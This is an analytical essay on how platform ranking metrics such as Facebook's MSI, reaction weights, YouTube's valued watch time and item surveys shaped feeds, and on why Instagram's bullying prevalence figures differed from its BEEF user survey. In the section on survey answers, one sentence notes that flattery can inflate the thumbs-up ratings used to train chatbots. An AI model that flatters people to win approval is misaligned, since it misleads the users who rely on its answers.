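A hypothetical publisher has a million followers. Under the old formula, each of its posts reaches 20% of them, whether calm or hostile. Under the new formula, a calm post reaches 10% and a hostile one 30%. While Facebook tests the new formula on 1% of users, a calm post reaches 199,000 people and a hostile one 201,000, so the publisher will hardly notice the difference. After a full launch, a calm post reaches 100,000 and a hostile one 300,000, which gives the publisher a strong reason to post hostile material.

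Suppose that half of its posts were hostile before the launch and 80% are hostile a year later, like those of the Polish party. Facebook has kept some users on the old formula as a holdout. The table gives the share of this publisher's posts in each group's feeds that are hostile:

| When Facebook compares the groups | Old formula | New formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before launch | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
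| Holdout a year after launch | 80% | 92% | 12 points |

The launch actually raised the share from 50% to 92%, an increase of 42 points. The early test detects 25 points of that increase, and only if someone counts hostile posts. The holdout detects just 12, because users on the old formula now see the publisher's angrier posts too. A holdout is useful for measuring slow effects on readers, but here waiting longer makes the estimate less accurate.

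A political party in Poland writes for Poles, so Facebook could have seen more of the effect by delaying MSI for six months in some countries and comparing what parties posted there and elsewhere. The comparison would have been rough, because there are few countries and each has its own politics. It would also have worked badly for a publisher such as BuzzFeed, which has readers in many countries.

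Facebook already knew that its feed affected people's posting. The producer-side experiments and the tests with extra likes both depended on this. But the experiments in the documents tested whether people would post more, while the parties were describing a change in what they posted.

### Reshares and the April 2020 decision

Facebook's researchers found that much of the problem came from the emphasis on reshared posts. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," they wrote in internal memos. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing its role for civic and health topics cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

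Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a proposal to extend the change. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote to colleagues that April. He was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Facebook used its meaningful social interactions (MSI) score as a guardrail metric, so a change that reduced false or divisive posts could launch only if it didn't lower MSI by much. But a hostile comment could earn as many points as a friendly one, so a change that removed more hostile arguments would lower MSI further and be more likely to be blocked.

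Haugen told the Senate that employees' bonuses depended on MSI and suggested that this explained the decision. She stressed that this was only her interpretation and that of the Journal reporter Horwitz. Zuckerberg has made contrary statements about how the company rewards its staff, according to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary*. Stepanov's note is good evidence of what Zuckerberg decided and the condition he set, but it doesn't mention bonuses.

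The narrower repair had a weakness too. It applied only to posts that Facebook's software recognised as being about civic or health topics. Haugen said the software missed 80% to 90% of such posts, and Facebook lacked good software for many languages. In an undated post, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, staff acknowledged poor coverage in many countries at risk of violence and announced a one-month test there. The test gave each of three changes to 1% of users:

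- slowing posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
- showing people fewer posts that had already been reshared at least twice
- removing downstream MSI from posts on every topic

None of these changes required software to understand a post. A test this small probably understates their effect. If only 1% of users have a feed that discourages reshares, the other 99% keep the reshare chains going, and many of the posts still reach the 1%. Giving everyone the change would shorten the chains for everyone.

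### The angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook added the reactions "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry", and from 2017 each counted as much as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes the later arguments about these weights, including one employee's warning that favouring controversial posts could let in more "spam/abuse/clickbait". The meaning of an "angry" click was also unclear. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although this would make Facebook show them more of the same. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the headline of Merrill and Oremus's article for singling out anger, since all the new reactions had the same weight. The criticism is fair about what Facebook intended, though equal weights can still have unequal effects.

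In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts. That July, staff proposed cutting the weights of "angry", "haha" and "wow", which were more common on toxic posts. Facebook dropped the worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" in the decision not to distinguish between emotions. The proposal failed again later in 2019.

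Facebook lowered the weight of all reactions to the equivalent of four likes in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. It did not cut "angry" to zero until September 2020, when it also set "love" and "sad" at two. Even then, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

Afterwards the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active on Facebook. Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of the reductions, and Facebook adjusted other weights in the same round, so it's hard to say how much of the drop came from changing the angry button's weight. Still, the result suggests that at least some of the harmful content hadn't been increasing activity.

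The angry button's effect would have been easy to overlook in site-wide totals. A 2020 document listed 429 million angry clicks a week, against 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would add up to about 2 billion points, less than 2% of the total from these three buttons. But a ranking formula scores each post separately, and on some posts most of the reactions could be angry.

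Other high weights caused similar trouble. Until the changes of 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes. The weight for live video could reach 600. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores also had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. When Facebook's software flagged such a post as harmful and halved its score, the post still had 500 million points and stayed at the top of the feed.

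### Facebook's reply

Facebook gave its main defence in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal memo from autumn 2021. The company argued that political polarisation in the United States had been rising for decades before social media existed, and had fallen in several countries where social media was popular. The MSI change followed internal and external research that found engaging with friends and family was better for people's well-being. It conceded in the memo that users might see more posts from a relative with extreme views, but said that hate speech made up only about 0.05% of what people saw. Zuckerberg separately called it "deeply illogical" to suppose that Facebook promoted anger for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads beside angry content.

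The argument about polarisation is a good answer to the claim that Facebook was its main cause. Later experiments with Facebook and Instagram feeds also give the company some support. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that changing the algorithm for a few months altered what people saw but not their political attitudes. But staff made a narrower claim in their memos, that the formula rewarded outrage and publishers were responding to it, and this could be true even if Facebook wasn't the main cause of polarisation. The hate speech figure doesn't refute the memos either, because most hostile arguments and sensational headlines don't break any rules. Research on the benefits of talking to friends provides little evidence about strangers arguing under a party's post.

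Reuning, a political scientist, and two colleagues tested the effect on parties from outside the company. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, examined more than a thousand local parties in the United States. Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, gives the number of times people shared the parties' posts:

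| Period | Local Democratic parties | Local Republican parties |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2018 | 222,297 | 150,862 |
| January–June 2019 | 800,659 | 1,684,586 |

Shares of Democratic posts rose to 3.6 times their earlier level, and shares of Republican posts rose to about 11 times theirs. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate when a sudden change most likely occurred, and the result was late 2018. They found no such change on Twitter.

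Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) reports that Meta told NBC News the findings were "implausible", because MSI had reduced public content in feeds, and blamed a divisive election cycle. The election alone doesn't explain why the change in engagement appeared only on Facebook. But that change came many months after MSI launched in January. Parties and their supporters may have taken time to adapt, or there may have been other causes, such as later changes to the feed. Reuning said that the researchers couldn't identify the cause without access to the algorithm. They counted shares, comments and reactions, so their results don't show that the posts became angrier or that more people saw them.

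### What would have shown the problem by mid-2018?

Facebook could react quickly when a metric it cared about fell. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it would rely less on MSI and show more video. Its data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly that summer and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. But the survey question was about the feed in general, so the data scientists couldn't learn why from the answers.

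A survey about particular comment threads would have come closer to the cause. During the three tests before launch, Facebook could have shown people a thread they had read the day before and asked whether it was worth their time. Suppose the new formula raised the number of threads people read by 10%, but the share they found worthwhile fell from 60% to 50%. For every 100 threads people used to read, they would now read 110, and the number of worthwhile ones would drop from 60 to 55, yet MSI would rise. The survey could have worked in an ordinary A/B test, because readers in the two groups saw different threads. Facebook did later use a survey of individual comments to evaluate changes to MSI, according to the list of documents that Cameron and colleagues published. But some people enjoy an argument and might call a hostile thread worthwhile, and the survey would miss anyone who had stopped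 reading because of the hostility.

A guardrail on hostile comments would help with that. Human reviewers could label a random sample of 10,000 comments from each group, so the test wouldn't depend on detecting toxic comments automatically, which staff in 2019 considered technically difficult. If 5% were hostile under the old formula and 6% under the new one, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Facebook could have decided in advance to stop the launch if the share of hostile comments rose that much. The reviewers would need to know the local culture as well as the language. In Myanmar, for example, Facebook staff learned that people take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

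Neither measurement covers what publishers do after a launch. To measure that, Facebook could have had people rate a monthly sample of posts from a few hundred news and party pages in each of several countries, starting before January 2018. It would also have needed countries without the new formula for comparison. Hagey and Horwitz cite research by the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. MSI launched during that period, but so much else was happening in Spanish politics that the figure can't show how much the formula contributed. From late 2018, Facebook might have been able to use the 11 countries where it relied less on MSI as a comparison, although it had chosen them because of how people there used the product.

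Tracking publishers might still have shown little by mid-2018, because Peretti wrote in the autumn and the change in local American parties also dates from late that year. But tracking could have given Facebook its own evidence about the Polish and Spanish parties before its researchers wrote up the parties' complaints in April 2019.

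## Does asking users what they value change the picture?

An interaction score can record that someone spent twenty minutes arguing under a post, but not whether they were glad of it afterwards. Economists call wants inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences" and wants people express when asked "stated preferences". Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences. To learn about stated preferences, a company can use an item survey, asking users about a single post or video, for example "Was this worth your time?"

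### Why longer visits can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, the host refills it, though the guest may have hoped the host would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have made sense if it had held salad. A platform has a harder decision than the host because it doesn't know which of its content is chips and which is salad.

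Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stop. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that it may get stuck there. The model uses four quantities:

- v, the average value of an item to the reflective side while it still wants more
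- W, the value of doing something else with the time
- q, the chance after each item that the reflective side wants another
- p, the chance that an item makes the impulsive side carry on, which the authors call "moreishness"

The averages for a user who opens the app are then:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers those they saw on impulse after they would rather have stopped. Suppose an item is worth 2 points and the time it takes is worth 1. Here are three possible feeds:

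| Feed | Items wanted | Items seen on impulse | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting (q = 0.95, p = 0) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |

An A/B test of session length would find almost no difference between the last two feeds, though one doubles the user's benefit and the other removes 90% of it. Return visits wouldn't reveal the problem either, because users in the model keep coming back as long as the net benefit is above zero. If p rises slightly more, to 0.92, the benefit turns negative and the user abruptly quits.

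The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, so the mistake doesn't depend on greed. Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse, if content takes longer to satisfy them and each item is worth less to them. One example from the paper is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest two ways surveys could help. A company could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming. The company could also ask how long people had wanted to stay, which would separate the 20 items in the table from the 19. Minimising regret would be a poor goal, though, since someone who never opens the app has nothing to regret. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that a user's reflective side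 is right, but people sometimes feel guilty about harmless fun.

### YouTube's move from clicks to satisfaction

YouTube has changed its measure of success twice. Its original measure, clicks, was misleading even when viewers were honest. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow gives the example of someone who looks for footage of a punch, finds a man in his living room talking about it, and tries another video, then another. YouTube counted each click as a success even though the video had disappointed the viewer.

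In March 2012 YouTube began to choose suggested videos by watch time. It also began to consider how much a suggestion added to the whole visit, beyond the next video. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old system to counting the 20 television shows a person flicks past instead of the ones they watch to the end. YouTube later reported that views immediately fell by 20%.

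This made it harder for the man in his living room to succeed, because viewers left within seconds. YouTube justified the change with the same reasoning as the party host, telling video-makers in 2012, "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier." It added that longer viewing would also bring its partners more revenue. YouTube warned them that stretching their videos might backfire, but Chen remembers that optimizing for watch time led to longer videos.

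Goodrow later conceded that not all watch time is equal, and gave the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore introduced "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their time only if they give it four or five. If two people each watch for 20 minutes and rate the video five and two stars, watch time is 40 minutes and valued watchtime is 20. YouTube trains a model on these ratings to predict how other viewers would have rated what they watched. On an undated help page, YouTube lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the system's two goals.

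A cut-off of four stars may be too generous. Practitioners told Cunningham and colleagues that they struggle to get answers other than four or five on five-point scales. YouTube has also used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", on which four of the five options are favourable. This scale separates good videos from excellent ones but gives a disappointed viewer only one option.

People can also be satisfied with something false. Goodrow's example is a viewer who loves videos claiming that the earth is flat. YouTube uses trained evaluators to judge the accuracy and potential harm of a sample of videos, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. These judgements can overrule the satisfaction score.

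Such corrections may reduce engagement less than they first appear to. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it was higher than in a holdout group that still had the old ranking.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how Facebook asked users the broader question of whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The team trained a model to predict these ratings and moved the worst posts down the feed.

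In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce their visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never changed the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority to make decisions. His first point is compatible with the summary, since a fall in visits can be the deciding factor without being the only one. But Roose and colleagues don't report how far visits fell, so it is hard to judge how much use Facebook was protecting.

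It is also unclear what the fall meant for users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, removing moreish posts shortens visits but makes people more willing to come back. Facebook saw the opposite, perhaps because it asked users about the world rather than about themselves. Someone can enjoy a post that mocks the other party and still think such posts do harm. The fall might also have been temporary, like YouTube's. Facebook could have checked this by giving the stronger version to a random group for six months.

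A company can do much to shape the result by choosing which question to ask. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. A company could use the same method to avoid demoting popular posts.

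### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with its users' stated preferences. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and the ten newest from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, judging the emotions and hostility in each one and saying how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

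The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the newest tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary:

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
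| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, so engagement was of some use as a guide. But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the newest ones. Both sets reflect the accounts people chose to follow, so those choices alone don't explain the extra anger.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, but almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, and there were fewer tweets from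 that side.

Changing how ties were broken reduced this problem. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they favoured the less hostile tweet instead, hostility fell sharply without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. This rule goes beyond what users asked for by adding a judgement about what is good for public debate.

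Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have visited Twitter less. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to work with, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, offer a possible explanation for the gap. They asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own.

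Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, but replies didn't, probably because people often reply in order to disagree. X's formula has given replies far more weight than likes, so it may show people more posts like the ones they objected to. This explanation is tentative because the personal engagement data consist of 961 actions by 149 people, and the researchers didn't test the effect of changing the weights.

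### What the companies have tried

By the time of Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, five of the seven platforms present were already using item surveys. Documents from Facebook give some results for these and for other signals that don't depend on predicted engagement alone:

| Signal | Result at Facebook |
|---|---|
| Predicted answers to "worth your time", used to rank political posts | 12% fewer views of misinformation in a 15-day test in 2020 |
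| Predicted dislikes, learned partly from people closing posts | 8–10% less "viral inflammatory content", and a 3.3% rise in a "worth your time" survey measure |
| Engagement from politically mixed users | An association with more respectful comments and less engagement with bullying |

On most platforms, only a few percent of users touch direct controls, such as a button to see less of something, and some use them strategically, for instance by reporting opponents' posts. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets people type what they want in ordinary language and adds each item's predicted match with that request to its ranking score. In a small study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd felt more in control and more satisfied with their recommendations.

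Surveys about life in general are much less useful for choosing a ranking formula. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare those whose feeds used its new interaction score with a holdout group whose feeds went without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. In another holdout test that year, the score raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Neither comparison could measure the effect of changes in what publishers posted. Ranking changes have more effect on answers about specific experiences, such as unwanted contact from strangers, which is why Instagram's surveys of harm asked about particular events.

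Companies have a commercial reason to use item surveys if satisfied users come back more often. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that predicted answers to at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term use, but that predicted answers to others did not. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction after the company added predicted survey answers to its ranking of short videos. The survey asks "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). That question may improve recommendations, but a compulsive gambler could answer "very well" about a gambling video even if watching it is bad for them.

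The largest outside test suggests that what users like and what is good for society can also conflict. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test alternative feeds with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. A control group kept the normal feeds, and the others got one of five alternatives. These promoted constructive posts, demoted hostile ones, added reliable news, or showed political posts likely to appeal to both sides or challenge stereotypes.

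Taken together, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This reduction is small, but the gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being, and people rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse.

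One of the five feeds promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones. It reduced the researchers' polarisation index by 0.042 standard deviations, with no statistically significant fall in users' ratings. Another feed, which added news, reduced polarisation by a similar 0.044 but lowered the ratings by 0.068. A company that relied only on user ratings would reject the news feed, regardless of any political benefit. The study covered only desktop computers and couldn't measure how publishers would respond if everyone had the new feeds, so a platform-wide change might have larger effects.

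### Where survey answers mislead

Few people answer surveys, so feeds usually rely on predicted answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the top 1% of posts by predicted score average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean prediction, but only about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean for the answers people would give. The feed would still improve, but far less than predicted.

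Predicting survey answers may also reintroduce engagement signals. Meta (2026) describes survey answers as "extremely sparse" and says its model uses existing predictions of user actions to fill the gaps. For someone who has never answered a survey, the predicted answer may therefore depend heavily on what they are likely to click or watch.

The real answers have problems too. A viewer may rate a video highly as it ends, then regret the next morning having stayed up late. People may also say they want documentaries because it sounds better than wanting gossip. Practitioners at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found that users answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it might anger others. Asking about others can avoid some embarrassment, but the answers are guesses about other people.

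Once predicted satisfaction affects a video's reach, video-makers have a reason to learn what raises the prediction. They might ask for five stars or tell viewers what they want to hear. YouTube keeps some survey answers out of its training data and checks its predictions against them. This can show that a model has started to predict badly, but not that a video earned its five stars through flattery. Flattery can also raise the thumbs-up ratings that companies use to train chatbots.

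Users also can't report a harm they haven't noticed. A viewer who enjoys flat-earth videos won't call them misleading, and someone who has slowly become more hostile to the other party may blame the other party. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by asking all participants how they felt about each party and comparing the randomly assigned groups, so nobody had to notice a change in themselves or connect it with their feed. But the method works only for harms researchers think to ask about, and it needs people to keep answering. The study's first survey received 16,823 responses and its last 3,739.

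## Why did Instagram users report more harm than the official figures?

Two of Meta's figures for bullying on Instagram in 2021 look hard to reconcile. The company said that 5 to 6 of every 10,000 content views on Instagram in the third quarter were of bullying or harassment (Reuters, *Facebook gives estimate of bullying, harassment on its platforms for first time*, 2021). But in a survey Instagram ran that summer, 28% of users said they had witnessed bullying or harassment in the previous seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned as a consultant on Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021, argues in *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram* that the official figure misrepresents how many people see bullying.

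Both figures can be correct, because one counts views and the other counts people.

### How prevalence is calculated

Facebook calculates prevalence by sampling the content people saw and labeling how much of it breaks the rules (Facebook, 2019). A post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post seen once. Facebook compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The sample includes posts that nobody reported and no software detected, which a count of removed posts would miss, so Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric.

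But a concentration doesn't tell you how many people were harmed. Suppose an invented app has a million users, and each sees 1,000 posts and comments a week, for a billion views in total. In one week, 100,000 of these users each have one upsetting experience:

| What upset them | People | Counts towards prevalence? |
|---|---|---|
| A public post that breaks the rules | 20,000 | Yes |
| A public comment that the rules allow | 30,000 | No |
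| A private message | 50,000 | No |

Prevalence is 20,000 in a billion views, or 0.002%, but a survey would find that 10% of users had a bad week. Even if the company counted all 100,000 incidents, prevalence would rise only to 0.01%, because the total is still about a billion views.

The same arithmetic explains much of the gap on Instagram. If 5.5 in 10,000 views are of bullying, and these views are spread at random, someone who sees 600 items a week (fewer than 90 a day) has a 28% chance of seeing at least one. The survey's 28% therefore doesn't prove that the official figure was wrong or that Meta defined bullying too narrowly. In practice, bullying is probably concentrated in some people's feeds, which would lower the share who see it, but the survey's broad definition, which included insulting people or leaving them out, would raise that share.

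Béjar gives Instagram's official figure as 0.08%. This seems to be a mix-up, since 0.08% is the figure for Facebook in Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022). Instagram's figure was lower, so the contrast is even larger than he says.

The accounting firm EY concluded, in an assessment included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), that the company had fairly stated its enforcement metrics for late 2021 according to its own criteria. But those criteria leave room for judgement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter because of changes to reviewers' training and procedures. Users may therefore have seen no more nudity than before.

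### What Instagram asked its users

Instagram named its survey after the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. Instagram's report on the survey became public in January 2024 as an exhibit in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. The state has since won a judgment worth $942 million, according to the case briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

Meta's older survey, TRIPS, focused on experiences that broke the rules. For BEEF, researchers drew up a list of 22 issues from all the channels through which users complained, then asked each user in a random sample about five of them, chosen at random. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". Without the middle answer, people tend to report older experiences as recent ones, according to the TRIPS documentation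 in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023).

People who reported at least one of the five issues got follow-up questions about one of them, which the software picked. The questions covered where on Instagram it happened, how often, what the person felt and for how long, what they did about it, and whether they knew the other account. They also covered whether the experience had discouraged the person from posting and whether they had felt supported by Instagram.

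In total, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week. The exhibit gives these shares by age:

| Age | At least one issue in the past week |
|---|---|
| 13–15 | 54.1% |
| 16–17 | 57.3% |
| 18–21 | 55.7% |
| 45 and over | 31.2% |

The finding that half of Instagram's users had an issue in a given week is a poor measure of harm, because the 22 issues included threats but also seeing too many ads, having trouble posting a picture, and the app crashing. When the researchers multiplied each issue's rate by how often it happened to people, ads came top. The finding also undercounts people who had any of the 22 issues, because the survey asked each person about only five. If the issues were unrelated, about 96% of users would have had at least one. People with one problem probably tend to have others, so the true share is likely to be lower. The results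 for single issues are much more useful than the total.

Users aged 13 to 15 had the highest rates for eight of the 22 issues, more than any other age group. In that group, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls said someone had bullied them in the past week. Girls more often felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, a problem a later section covers.

Answers to the follow-up questions also suggested possible remedies. Among people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said they had received them in direct messages. Strangers made 93.8% of the advances, and people the respondent knew offline made only 2.1%. Limiting messages from strangers might therefore greatly reduce these advances, while removing public posts faster would have little effect. According to Béjar, Meta published no figure for unwanted advances.

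### Correcting the figure for young teenagers

On 5 October 2021, Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in the past week. Instagram's researchers later corrected this to 13%. Béjar explains in his notes that the first figure covered only young teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience. Since 54.1% of the age group had done so, the share of the whole group is:

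0.541 × 0.244 = 0.132, or about 13%

The email's figure for being bullied had the same error. Multiplying it by 0.541 reduces it from 21.8% to 11.8%, which lies between the exhibit's rates for boys and girls, as an overall rate should.

Even after the correction, about one in eight young teenagers (13%) received advances in a given week. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), submitted to a Senate subcommittee, states that the monthly figure must be higher. The monthly figure depends on whether the same teenagers receive advances each week. If they do, it is also 13%. If each week is independent of the last, it is 43%. Instagram could have found out by surveying the same teenagers for several weeks. If strangers kept contacting the same accounts, Instagram could have given those accounts extra protection.

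### Did Instagram's changes help?

The researchers surveyed users of the live product and a holdout group that had not received the changes Instagram's well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. The design is strong because it can show whether those changes reduced harm as users experience it.

In the survey, users of the live product were less likely to report seeing disturbing violence and less likely to have trouble posting, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The exhibit describes no other statistically significant differences.

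Instagram also didn't ask the holdout users about issues that no team was working on. It asked only users of the live product, which saved money. But a guardrail metric is most useful for harms that a team isn't trying to affect, and without the holdout users' answers, Instagram couldn't tell from the survey whether a change had made a neglected problem worse.

The holdout comparison may also have missed some real improvements. Suppose Instagram starts warning people before they post a hurtful comment. Holdout users don't get the warning, but most of the comments they receive come from people who do. Bullying would fall in both groups, and the comparison would show little of the benefit. As with Facebook's 2018 score, a comparison between countries would give a better estimate.

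### How many answers does a survey need?

The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point between the groups. The standard formula for the number of answers needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of people with the problem in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 13% from 12%:

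n = 7.84 × (0.13 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.01² ≈ 17,100

Larger differences need far fewer answers:

| Rates to tell apart | Answers per group |
|---|---|
| 13% and 12% | 17,100 |
| 13% and 11% | 4,100 |
| 13% and 10% | 1,800 |
| 13% and 6.5% | 320 |

Each person answered only five of the 22 questions, so a group would need about 75,000 respondents to produce 17,100 answers to every question. Béjar says the survey covered hundreds of thousands of people worldwide, so Instagram could collect samples of this size.

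The same change is much harder to detect among young teenagers. If 5% of respondents were aged 13 to 15, a test group would need about 340,000 answers to a question to include 17,100 from that age range. A test large enough to detect the change among all users could therefore miss a rise in unwanted advances towards children. Instagram could avoid this by deliberately surveying more teenagers.

### Why so little content came down

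Béjar told Zuckerberg that only 1% of people with a bad experience reported it and that 2% of those reports led to the content's removal, so about two in every 10,000 people with a bad experience got the content taken down.

These rates probably exaggerate the failure, because they seem to cover all kinds of bad experience, including app crashes, which can't be taken down, and too many ads, which few people would report. Separate rates for bullying and unwanted advances would have been fairer.

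But the removal rate is also low because much of what upsets users breaks no rule, and better enforcement wouldn't change that. When Béjar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her but didn't come close to breaking the rules. During his first period at the company, which ended in 2015, Béjar's team had found that well over 90% of the problems people reported broke no rule. In half of the cases that teenagers described as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider, who might not know, for example, that a classmate had posted a photo to be cruel.

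Facebook had similar evidence from 2018. In a study that Béjar gave to Congress, two in five users had an experience they considered bad in a given week, and users rated content that nearly broke the rules just as harmful as content that broke them.

According to Béjar's email, nobody at the company knew in 2021 how much of the content behind these experiences broke the rules. He suggested that it might be less than 10%. Instagram could have found out by asking survey respondents to identify the post or message that had upset them and, with their permission, having reviewers check whether it broke the rules. If most of this content did, Instagram needed to enforce its rules better. If hardly any did, it needed different rules, or tools that help people without removing anything. The TRIPS team had already listed linking survey answers to particular pieces of content among its goals for the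 next two years.

### How far to trust the answers

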